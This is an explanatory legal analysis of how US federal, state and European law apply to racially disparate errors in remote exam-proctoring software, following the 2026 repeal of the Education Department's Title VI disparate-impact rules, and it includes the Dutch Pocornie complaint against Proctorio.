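The U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) does not appear to have published a decision on whether proctoring software discriminates by race. OCR's online *Reading Room* links to a search of resolution agreements, but OCR can close a complaint without one, so students may have raised the issue without any public record. The closest thing to a precedent is an example in OCR's 2024 guidance on AI, in which OCR would probably have had reason to investigate a dishonesty charge based on an AI-writing detector.

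### The repeal, from December 2025 to July 2026

The effects rules were almost as old as Title VI. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued the first one in December 1964, five months after President Johnson signed the Act, and other agencies copied it. The Department of Justice adopted its own version in 1966 and repealed it on 10 December 2025, following President Trump's executive order against disparate-impact liability. It removed:

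- the general ban on criteria or methods that "have the effect of" discriminating by race, colour or national origin;
- the words "or effect" from a rule about where recipients of funding build or locate their facilities;
- a provision on affirmative action, which in some cases required recipients to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination;
- a provision on employment practices that tend to cause discrimination against the people whom a funded programme serves.

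That rule covered only recipients of Justice Department funding. The Department of Commerce made a similar change in April 2026, and the Department of Transportation's repeal took effect on 11 June, according to the Federal Register (2026).

The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) eliminates disparate-impact liability from the department's Title VI regulations. The department announced the repeal on 23 July 2026, and the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register the next day (volume 91, page 46733). It removes the ban on neutral criteria or methods with discriminatory effects, which a complaint about proctoring would have relied on. Nixon Peabody reports that the department also removed the duty to take affirmative steps to overcome past discrimination and a provision that extended disparate-impact principles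 to employment.

Universities must still keep compliance data and give it to the Department of Education on request. The New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* quotes the department's assurance that schools must still take reasonable steps to end a hostile educational environment. That duty mainly concerns racial harassment, and a student would struggle to argue that repeated software alerts amount to harassment.

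### The dispute over the repeal

The government argues mainly from the text of Title VI, which doesn't mention effects. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Congress did authorise agencies to write rules that "effectuate" the ban, but the Justice Department argues that a rule against unintentional effects is too broad for that purpose. It also cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

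Defenders of the old rules can point out that officials adopted the first one almost as soon as the Act became law, and that administrations of both parties kept such rules for decades. This history suggests that the government long considered them consistent with Title VI. But the Supreme Court has not squarely upheld them since *Sandoval*, and its comments in that case favour the government, so a challenge based only on the meaning of Title VI is unlikely to succeed.

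The government also has constitutional doubts about liability for unequal outcomes. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious college admissions. Both departments argue, as the Office of Legal Counsel does about employers, that fear of this liability leads schools to treat students differently by race. As with hiring tests, that concern applies less to a university that replaces a faulty detector for everybody than to one that sets a different flagging threshold for each race. The U.S. Department of Education claimed in its announcement that the old rules allowed "demographic data alone" to establish a violation, but this omits the stage at which an institution could justify its policy.

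Lower compliance costs are another stated reason, but the Justice Department said limited data made its rule's costs and benefits hard to quantify. The department had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and did not track how many were solely about disparate impact. It described its enforcement of the effects rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic".

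Rules can influence universities even when agencies seldom enforce them. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a former OCR official, told Walsh and Sawchuk that schools wrote their policies with disparate impact in mind, and that the incentive to do so would now disappear. The government also believes the rules changed schools' behaviour, but describes the result as racial balancing rather than the removal of unfair barriers.

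Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the repeal in a joint statement, published in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). They argued that discrimination is not always overt and that the repealed rules removed unjustified barriers. They cited discipline policies that look neutral but harm Black and Native American students while schools ignore better alternatives. They also called it indefensible to change the regulations without public comment.

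Agencies normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Education Department relied on an exemption from these steps in the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers rules about grants, loans, benefits and contracts. The argument has some merit because Title VI is a condition on federal money. The Justice Department lists earlier civil rights rules that agencies issued in the same way, including changes to disability rules in 1981.

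The Education Department may be unable to rely on the grants exemption, however, because the General Education Provisions Act, which governs much of its work, limits its use of the exemption to the first competition under a new grant programme and to cases of extreme hardship. If a court decided that this limit covers Title VI regulations, it could overturn the repeal for the lack of a comment period alone. Nixon Peabody also expects challengers to argue that the rule is arbitrary because it reverses decades of policy.

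By early December 2026, apparently nobody had sued over the Education Department's rule. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) mentions a lawsuit by fair housing groups over disparate impact, but that case concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lending rules. Even a successful challenge would only restore OCR's power to pursue complaints about discriminatory effects. OCR could still decline to use that power, and under *Sandoval* students could not sue in its place.

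Changes at OCR make such complaints less likely to succeed anyway. Education Week (2026) reports that, under an agreement from the summer of 2026, OCR refers complaints to the Justice Department for "evaluation, investigation, and attempted resolution". OCR still makes the final decision on whether to take enforcement action. K-12 Dive reports that the Education Department did not specify whether it would refer all complaints or only some types. Modan (2026, *Trump administration*) reports that the two departments also announced in October that they would no longer rely on seven guidance documents from 2015 to 2023.

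### What counts as intent

Students can sue a university that illegally and intentionally discriminates against them. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which applies to government bodies, also binds public universities. The Supreme Court has interpreted Title VI as banning the same discrimination as that clause, so the question of intent is essentially the same under both.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional claim by Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, who had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court reasoned that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself establish a discriminatory purpose. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* reports that, in University of Louisville data from autumn 2020, students with darker skin had about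 five times as many flags as students with lighter skin. A judge applying *Davis* would probably consider that gap relevant but insufficient to prove a discriminatory purpose.

People seldom announce a discriminatory purpose, so courts also look at circumstantial evidence. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court set out several kinds of evidence that could reveal a racial motive, although it found too little of it in that case. In a proctoring dispute, a student could look for:

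| Evidence of intent | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Unequal effects | The software loses Black students' faces far more often |
| History | The university has punished Black students more harshly for similar conduct |
| Sequence of events | The university makes flags count for more soon after Black enrolment rises |
| Departures from normal practice | Staff watch the full recording before accusing other students, but not her |
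| Statements by decision-makers | An email links Black students with cheating |

If a student shows that race was one motive for an official decision, the university can try to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

The easiest intentional discrimination case to explain to a judge would be about an instructor rather than the software. Suppose the software marks two students as missing while both sit in plain view, and the instructor accepts the white student's explanation but gives the Black student a zero. The Black student would still need evidence that race was the reason, and the instructor might point to differences in the students' answers or earlier conduct.

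A student could have difficulty finding another student to compare herself with. Privacy rules restrict how universities share disciplinary records, and she normally cannot demand internal documents until her lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that make intentional discrimination plausible. A student who knows only that the software flagged her would have trouble doing so.

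### Can a university knowingly keep a biased tool?

If a university renews its contract after learning that the software loses track of dark-skinned faces more often, that knowledge helps the student's case, but it generally does not prove that the university intended to discriminate.

The leading case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference even though legislators knew it would exclude many women. The Court required proof that legislators had chosen the policy "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effects on women.

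By that standard, a university does not intentionally discriminate if it keeps the software because it is cheap or because changing it would disrupt exams. The decision may be careless or unfair, but the university is accepting the harm rather than seeking it. The same probably applies to a vendor that delays fixing its face detector to save money.

In *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick* (1979), a school desegregation case, the Supreme Court accepted that an action's foreseeable racial effects can help to prove a discriminatory purpose. A student's case would be stronger if the university's explanation were implausible. For example, cost could not explain why staff refused to switch on a better detector if the vendor offered it free and the university knew that it worked. A racial motive would become more plausible if the same staff promptly fixed a fault that affected mostly white students.

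In *Pryor v. NCAA* (2002), a federal appeals court let Black student-athletes pursue intentional discrimination claims over academic eligibility rules that relied partly on test scores. The claims could proceed because the athletes alleged that the NCAA had considered race when it adopted the rules and had expected them to exclude more Black athletes. The NCAA's stated goal of raising Black athletes' graduation rates did not defeat the claims at this early stage. The same allegations would not fit a university that bought proctoring software without thinking about race.

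Students sometimes win Title VI cases by showing deliberate indifference, which means that a school knew about discrimination and responded in a clearly unreasonable way. Courts developed this approach mainly for harassment cases, where somebody has targeted the student because of race and the question is whether the school is responsible for failing to stop it. With a faulty face detector, there may be no such person. A student could argue that ignoring repeated reports of racially biased errors is also deliberate indifference, but extending the doctrine this far would come close to restoring disparate-impact liability, which *Sandoval* makes difficult.

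The intent standard also gives universities a reason not to look for racial gaps. Before the repeal, an audit could help a university find a disparity before OCR did, then justify or remove it. Now, unless another law applies, an audit may mainly create a record that the university knew about the disparity. One reason to audit anyway, according to Nixon Peabody, is that data showing consistent use of neutral criteria can be the best evidence against a claim of intentional discrimination, but this helps a university only if its data are favorable.

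### Contract claims under Section 1981

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It binds private parties, unlike the Equal Protection Clause, and doesn't depend on federal funding, unlike Title VI. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to private schools that refused to admit Black children. Section 1981 could therefore apply to both a private university and a proctoring company.

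A student who sues the company would first have to identify a contract that gives her rights. The university's agreement to buy the software may give her none, but she may have accepted the company's own terms of service before the exam. If she sues a private university, she could rely on the contract created by enrolment and tuition. Students suing public universities and their officials normally have to use Section 1983.

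Section 1981 also covers only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court made the link to race harder to prove in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). A company owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen accused Comcast of refusing to carry its television channels because of race. Comcast said it had business reasons, such as limited capacity. A lower court let the case proceed on the theory that race was one factor in the refusal, but the Supreme Court required Allen's company to show that it would have received the contract if race had played no part.

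A student might be able to prove, with an experiment like Cook and colleagues' kiosk test, that the software would have found her face if her skin had been lighter. In that literal sense, her skin colour could be the cause of her flag. But *Comcast* did not remove the need to prove intent, and perhaps nobody at the company wanted to treat her worse.

The student could argue that the company discriminated intentionally by programming software that treats dark and light faces differently. That would be persuasive if the program's instructions referred to race or skin colour, for example by applying a stricter threshold to dark-skinned faces. But an ordinary detector applies the same procedure to every image. Its error rate may still depend on skin colour, but current law treats that as a case of unequal effects rather than intentional discrimination.

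### One student before and after July 2026

Suppose a Black student at a public university takes an exam in her room. She stays in front of the camera, but the software repeatedly fails to find her face, records several "missing from frame" flags and gives the session a high priority score. Her instructor sees the score and gives her a zero without watching the whole recording.

A student wrongly flagged as absent can challenge the flag more easily than one accused of looking at hidden notes, because the recording shows that she was there. If the university agrees to watch it, she may get her mark back without making a legal claim. But proving that the flag was wrong would not prove that the university discriminated by race, since Title VI does not prohibit ordinary mistakes.

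Suppose 3,000 Black students and 24,000 white students took proctored exams, and the university has flagged sessions from 600 of the Black students and 2,400 of the white students to check. Reviewers find that the student was in plain view the whole time in 360 of the Black students' sessions and 480 of the white students'. The software therefore wrongly marked 12% of all the Black students and 2% of all the white students as missing. These figures are invented, but they show the kind of evidence OCR could have requested. Differences in behaviour would not explain the gap, because reviewers checked who was in the frame.

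Under the old rules, the student could have complained to OCR about this pattern. The university would probably have justified the flags as a way to stop students from having someone else take the exam or leaving to look up answers. OCR could have accepted that goal and still asked why the university needed this detector, or why an instructor could impose a zero without watching the recording. A better detector or a mandatory review would serve the same goal with fewer false accusations. The student would have had a good case in theory, and an agreement with OCR could have changed the software and corrected other students' past grades as well as hers.

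In practice, her chances fell well before the repeal. The April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026) describes a complaint that Black boys with disabilities in Denver were disproportionately removed from class. OCR began investigating in 2021, but the investigation stalled after Trump took office in 2025. Colorado authorities, who received the same complaint, found civil rights violations and ordered new training.

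Since 24 July 2026, OCR has had no regulatory basis for pursuing a student's complaint if it concerns only unequal effects. Nixon Peabody expects OCR to narrow or dismiss such claims in pending cases too, so filing before the repeal may not help the student.

| Route | Whom she can challenge | Does she have to prove intent? | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR complaint about unequal effects | University | No | Closed |
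| OCR complaint about intentional discrimination | University | Yes | Open |
| Title VI lawsuit | University | Yes | Unchanged |
| Equal Protection claim | Officials at her public university | Yes | Unchanged |
| Section 1981 claim | Proctoring company, if she has a contract with it | Yes, and race must have made the difference | Unchanged |

On the facts so far, she would probably lose every claim that requires intent. The instructor relied on a faulty score, and nothing shows that race influenced the decision. Her case would be stronger if she found that the same instructor had watched white students' recordings before deciding whether to penalise them. It would be stronger still if the instructor had seen her in the frame and kept the zero, but cancelled a white student's penalty for the same error.

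If the university punished her for complaining about racial bias, she could also have a retaliation claim, even if she never proved that the original flag was discriminatory.

A student who wins a Title VI lawsuit could get the zero removed and might recover the cost of a course she had to repeat. But the Supreme Court has ruled out punitive damages under Title VI, and its decision in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a disability case, has led courts to refuse damages for emotional distress as well. A court can order the university to pay her lawyer's fees if she wins, but a lawyer would have to take on a difficult case about intent in which the damages may only cover the price of one chemistry course.

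## What do disability, state, privacy and constitutional law add?

Of the remaining US legal routes, only some states' civil rights laws clearly cover unintentional racial disparities. Disability law, privacy law and the constitutional rules on searches and fair procedure can restrict proctoring software or help a student contest a cheating flag, but they protect students regardless of race.

### Disability law

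Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars disability discrimination by universities that receive federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers public universities, private universities not controlled by religious organisations, and companies that offer exams for admission, licensing or professional certification. A testing company can therefore have duties to disabled candidates even if Title VI doesn't cover it.

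Disability law requires reasonable adjustments, and a student who asks for one doesn't have to show that anyone meant to harm her. For example, a student with nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, could ask the university to switch off gaze flags for her or provide a human proctor who knows about the condition. The university can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter the exam, but keeping the eyes still is not one of the skills a biology exam tests. The student normally has to disclose her disability and request the adjustment, which is difficult if she doesn't know that the software tracks her eyes.

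OCR described a similar case in Example 13 of the U.S. Department of Education's November 2024 guidance, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Proctoring software tracks a student's eye movements and flags those caused by her vision impairment. Her professor accuses her of cheating, and she fails the exam. She appeals and asks to take future tests without the software, but the university ignores the request and threatens to expel her if the software flags her again. OCR wrote that it would have reason to open an investigation, which is not a finding that the university broke the law.

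The Education Department has formally rescinded the guidance and keeps it online only as a historical document, with every page marked as rescinded. The guidance never had the force of law, so Section 504 is unchanged. A student in the same position can still complain to OCR or sue, but she can't cite Example 13 as OCR's current view.

None of the guidance's race examples involved proctoring. The closest was about a school whose facial recognition cameras repeatedly mistook Black students for people on a watch list. Staff pulled the students out of class and ignored their complaints, and classmates began calling Black students criminals. OCR treated this as a possible hostile environment.

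In some courts, disabled students can also challenge a policy's unintended effects on a whole group. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) that Section 504 covers some such effects. In *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let blind students sue over textbooks and websites they could not use. But the appeals court that covers Ohio rejected effects claims under Section 504 in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019). A student in California could therefore challenge a gaze rule's effect on everyone with an eye condition, while a student in Ohio might have to request an adjustment for herself instead.

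Neither kind of claim covers race. Suppose a Black student with nystagmus gets some flags because her eyes move involuntarily and others because the software loses track of her face. Disability law can give her relief from the first kind of flag but not the second, because dark skin is not a disability. A human proctor would probably solve both problems, but a Black student without a disability could not demand one under either law.

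### State bans on discriminatory effects

States can ban unintended discrimination even where federal law does not. California, Illinois and New Jersey do so for at least part of higher education.

| State law | Does it cover unintended racial effects? | What can a student sue for? | Does it cover private universities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Code, section 11135 | Yes | A court order | If they receive state assistance |
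| California Equity in Higher Education Act | Unsettled | A court order, possibly damages | Most of them |
| Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 | Yes | A court order and damages | No |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Yes | A court order and damages | Yes, except religious institutions |

In California, section 11135 and its regulations forbid state-run or state-funded programmes from using methods with a discriminatory effect. Another section expressly lets people sue to enforce those regulations, a right the Supreme Court refused to infer from Title VI in *Sandoval*. Section 11135 names California State University, but it is less clear whether a private university counts as receiving state assistance merely because its students hold state grants. The Equity in Higher Education Act covers universities that enrol students with state aid, but its text does not mention discriminatory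 effects. The Unruh Act, California's best-known civil rights law, generally requires proof of intent in race cases.

Illinois passed its Civil Rights Act two years after *Sandoval* and put the ban on discriminatory effects in the statute itself. The Act applies only to government bodies, so it should cover students at public universities but not those at private ones. Private employers in Illinois have had a stricter duty since January 2026, when using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect became a civil rights violation. The gap between job applicants and students therefore exists in state law too.

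New Jersey offers the broadest protection of the three. Its Law Against Discrimination lists colleges and universities among the places of public accommodation, and in December 2025 the state's civil rights agency adopted rules that explain how disparate impact applies to them. A student can complain to the agency or go directly to court.

In the earlier invented example, software wrongly marked 12% of Black students and 2% of white students as missing from the frame. Those figures could support a claim in New Jersey even if everyone at the university acted in good faith. The university could try to justify the flags, and the dispute would then proceed much as it would have at OCR before the 2026 repeal.

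No court appears to have applied any of these state laws to proctoring software. If an online student lives in New Jersey and her university is in a state without such a law, the two sides may argue over which state's law applies. A student suing a state university under state law usually has to do so in state court, because the Constitution limits such suits in federal court.

The federal government may also try to block state laws against discriminatory effects. The April 2025 executive order on disparate impact told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides these laws or whether they are unconstitutional. The order does not invalidate any state law, but a university sued by a student could raise the same arguments.

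### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required organisations to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including in education. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. In May, the state replaced it with a narrower law that, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

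The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in which automated technology materially influences a person's access to, among other things, an "education opportunity". If the outcome is adverse, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can also request a human review, as far as commercially reasonable.

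The definition of that review suits proctoring well. The reviewer must be trained for the job, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not simply default to the system's output. An instructor who gives a zero because a bar on the screen is red would not meet this definition, but one who watches the recording and knows that the detector works poorly in dim rooms might.

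But a flagged student may not be able to use the law at all:

- The adverse decision has to restrict an opportunity. An expulsion clearly does, but a zero on one midterm may not.
- The law exempts activities related to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification and monitoring. A university might argue that catching cheats is fraud prevention. The exemption also mentions controls "required under state or federal law", and if that phrase limits the whole exemption, most exam proctoring would fall outside it.
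- A student can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the law does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction, and a suspicion score is probably one or the other.
- Universities can meet most of these duties through their existing procedures for student records and appeals.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated.

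The law could still help a student who has a discrimination claim under other Colorado law. It preserves such claims, allows courts to divide fault between the university and the vendor, and voids contract terms that would make either pay for the other's discrimination. Vendors must tell their customers about known limitations and risks, but only if they market or license the product for influencing decisions of this kind. A vendor that says its flags never determine the outcome might argue that it has no such duty.

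The detailed rules were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require an organisation to disclose a person's score if it was a principal reason for the outcome. For proctoring, this could mean telling a student her suspicion score and what data produced it. However, the draft's education examples concern scholarships and admissions, so it is unclear whether the draft covers exam flags.

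The January starting date could also change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended because of it. The October version of the rules keeps the January date. Crenshaw's letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), quotes the state's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A university that relies on flags out of carelessness would probably not be an early target.

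### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The privacy organisation EPIC has since contested every federal move of this kind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. It overstates the limit on agencies, which can sometimes override a state law if Congress has given them that power.

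Congress could override state AI laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A rule about how a university uses a finished product might survive, depending on the final wording. General civil rights laws such as New Jersey's are less exposed than Colorado's AI law, because they apply to discrimination whether or not AI is involved. Congress does not appear to have passed the proposal by early December 2026.

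### Privacy law

Students have brought many of their privacy suits over proctoring under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and to publish a policy on when it will delete the data. A person can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, without proving any further harm. A vendor that negligently scanned 5,000 students without a release could owe $5 million. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation.

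Most universities face little risk from these suits. The Act exempts government bodies, including public universities, and financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. Federal judges have accepted that private universities are financial institutions because they lend money to students and handle federal student aid. The judges dismissed proctoring suits against Bradley, DePaul and Northwestern universities on that ground in 2022.

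Proctoring companies can't rely on a university's exemption from the Act. In *Patterson v. Respondus* (2022), a federal judge let students pursue claims against the maker of Respondus Monitor. But the Act may not cover every product. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it did not apply to numerical summaries of faces that could not identify anyone. A vendor could make the same argument if its software only finds a face or estimates gaze, but would have more difficulty if the software compares the student's face with an ID photo.

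The Act does not require detectors to be equally accurate across races. It allows a company that obtains a valid release to run a detector that misses Black students' faces ten times as often as white students'. A company can also owe millions for failing to obtain a release, even if its detector is perfectly fair. A lawsuit could still help indirectly, because the students' lawyers can demand documents about how the software works.

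California's Student Test Taker Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in 2023, bars proctoring companies in education from collecting, using, keeping or sharing more personal information than they need to provide the service, with some exceptions. It could stop a company from using exam recordings for unrelated purposes. It does not require the software to be accurate, and it appears to give students no express right to sue. A strict reading could make audits for racial bias harder, because auditors need recordings and information about students' race that the company does not need to run an exam.

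The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is probably more useful to a student contesting a flag. It gives her the right to inspect her education records within 45 days of asking. These normally include any recording or report of flags that the university, or a vendor acting for it, keeps about her. She could use the recording to show that she was in the frame. FERPA does not give her access to other students' records, so she can't use it to find out whether the software flags one race more often. If the university refuses access, she can complain to the Education Department but cannot sue under FERPA.

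### Room scans and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, which includes public universities. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, a student challenged a proctor's request that he show his bedroom to the webcam before a remote test. In August 2022, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that this was a search. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains that Cleveland State's status as a public institution mattered. The judge also found the search unreasonable, because people have an especially strong claim to privacy at home and the university had other ways to protect the test.

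In December the judge permanently barred Cleveland State from requiring Ogletree to do a room scan but refused to extend the order to other students, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cleveland State Student Wins Court Ban on Dorm Room Exam Scans* (2022). The ruling was therefore narrower than many headlines suggested. The university had already appealed, and PacerMonitor shows that the appeal ended on 4 December 2023. According to Benne's *The Constitution and Online Exams*, the ruling was later vacated for procedural reasons. It no longer has legal force, though other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

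A future court would have to decide whether the student consented to the scan. Ogletree did the scan when the proctor asked, and the judge did not decide whether that counted as consent. A student who must show her bedroom or miss the exam has little choice. Benne argues that courts should consider how little power a student has over a teacher, and should find consent only if the student knew she could refuse.

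Even a complete victory for Ogletree would have done little about gaze flags, because he objected to the camera's view of his room. A university can drop room scans and still analyse students' faces and eyes. The case also did not concern race. Students who share a crowded home may find a scan more intrusive, but a Fourth Amendment claim depends on the search itself, not on which groups it burdens most.

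### Due process at public universities

The Fourteenth Amendment requires a public university to use fair procedures before it takes away something the law protects. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even a short suspension from a public school requires notice of the accusation, an explanation of the evidence if the pupil denies it, and a chance to respond. Expulsion from a university generally requires more procedure than that. The Court treated academic judgments differently from discipline in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), so a bad grade requires much less.

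A zero for cheating is both a mark on an exam and a punishment for misconduct, and courts usually treat a finding of cheating as discipline. The student still has to show that she lost something the Constitution protects. A suspension is more likely to qualify than the zero and warning in the Broward College case. A court might also have found that the student's meeting with the professor and the dean in that case was sufficient due process, even if it doubted their conclusion.

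Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government. These factors strongly support watching the recording before suspending a student. This can take minutes and would immediately reveal a false "missing from frame" flag, though it would help less with a gaze flag.

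Due process may also require a university to reveal how a score was calculated. In a 2017 Houston case, teachers challenged a school district that used a private company's secret formula to rate them and could dismiss those with low ratings. A federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. A student suspended largely because of a suspicion score with undisclosed weights could make a similar argument. If the university instead relies on what a person saw in the recording, the formula matters much less.

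A student can use a due process claim to correct an individual mistake without proving anything about race. But a university can meet due process requirements by giving every accused student a fair hearing, even if it keeps using software that sends far more Black students to those hearings. The usual remedy is a new hearing rather than a finding of innocence. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without due process could recover no more than one dollar in nominal damages unless they proved an actual injury.

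The Fourteenth Amendment does not bind private universities, so their students have to rely on contract law, which in many states requires a university to follow the disciplinary procedures in its handbook. Whether a student has a claim may therefore depend on the handbook's wording. She may have one, for example, if the university promised that a trained person would review the evidence and the instructor only looked at the priority score.

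## How have Europe and Canada dealt with the same software?

Students in the European Union can challenge an exam's unintended racial effects because the Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers education as well as employment. The Directive bans indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact, unless the practice is objectively justified. A Dutch student used this law against a university that monitored its exams with Proctorio. Her claim about the software failed, but she got further than a US student probably could.

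### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, took exams with Proctorio in 2020–21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. Before the software let her see the questions, it used the webcam to check whether somebody was there. She regularly got the message "face not found" or "room too dark", according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). She also said that the software had cut off her access to the questions several times during one exam, and she had to log in again each time. She took her exams with a lamp shining in her face, which she said her white classmates did not have to do.

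The university denied that Pocornie's skin colour was the cause. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that the university's student ombudsman did not want to deal with her complaint and failed to refer her to the right authority. She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that judges discrimination complaints. Its rulings are not binding, and Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* notes that it cannot impose fines or award damages.

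In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim decision in her favour. Its press release, which appears in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives three reasons:

- Pocornie had no effective way to examine how the software worked. The EU's Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general evidence.
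- Academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin.
- Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her on some occasions.

The university had replied that Proctorio denied any discrimination and that an outside study commissioned by the company had found none. The Institute gave this little weight because nobody could inspect the study. It also found the university's log data incomplete because they lacked a sufficient comparison of Pocornie with other students. It therefore presumed discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. According to the Institute, this was the first case before it in which anyone had shown that algorithmic discrimination was plausible.

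The university responded with a statistical report by one of its professors. The Institute concluded from the login data that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students. During one exam she had taken longer to pass the checks and had needed to restart, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. On 17 October 2023 it ruled that the university had not discriminated against her by using Proctorio.

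The Institute also did not blame the university for failing to have the software screened for discrimination beforehand. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports the Institute's view that a university under pressure from the pandemic could rely on what Proctorio told it.

Pocornie did win on the handling of her complaint. The university took seven months to deal with it, and the Institute treated that delay as racial discrimination because Dutch equality law also requires institutions to handle discrimination complaints with care. In its statement *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure. It also said it would reconsider whether it could offer remote exams responsibly.

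### What the shifted burden of proof achieved

In a US lawsuit under Title VI, the burden of proving a racial motive stays with the student. But *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) explains that under all the EU's discrimination directives, the burden of proof shifts to the accused organisation once the claimant establishes a *prima facie* case. Pocornie didn't need to prove a motive or have Proctorio's code. General research and some undisputed problems with the software were enough to make the university produce evidence. The Institute also refused to accept a vendor's confidential study as an answer.

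EU law also defines direct discrimination more broadly than US law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that treating someone worse because of their race can be direct discrimination even without intent to discriminate. Software that applies the same procedure to every face would still usually raise a question of indirect rather than direct discrimination.

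### Why she still lost

The university only had to rebut the presumption for Pocornie herself. According to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the digital rights group analysed the professor's report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that the report did not prove the software fair. But the Institute chose to examine only her case, not the software's general performance. Its ruling expressly left open whether Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations.

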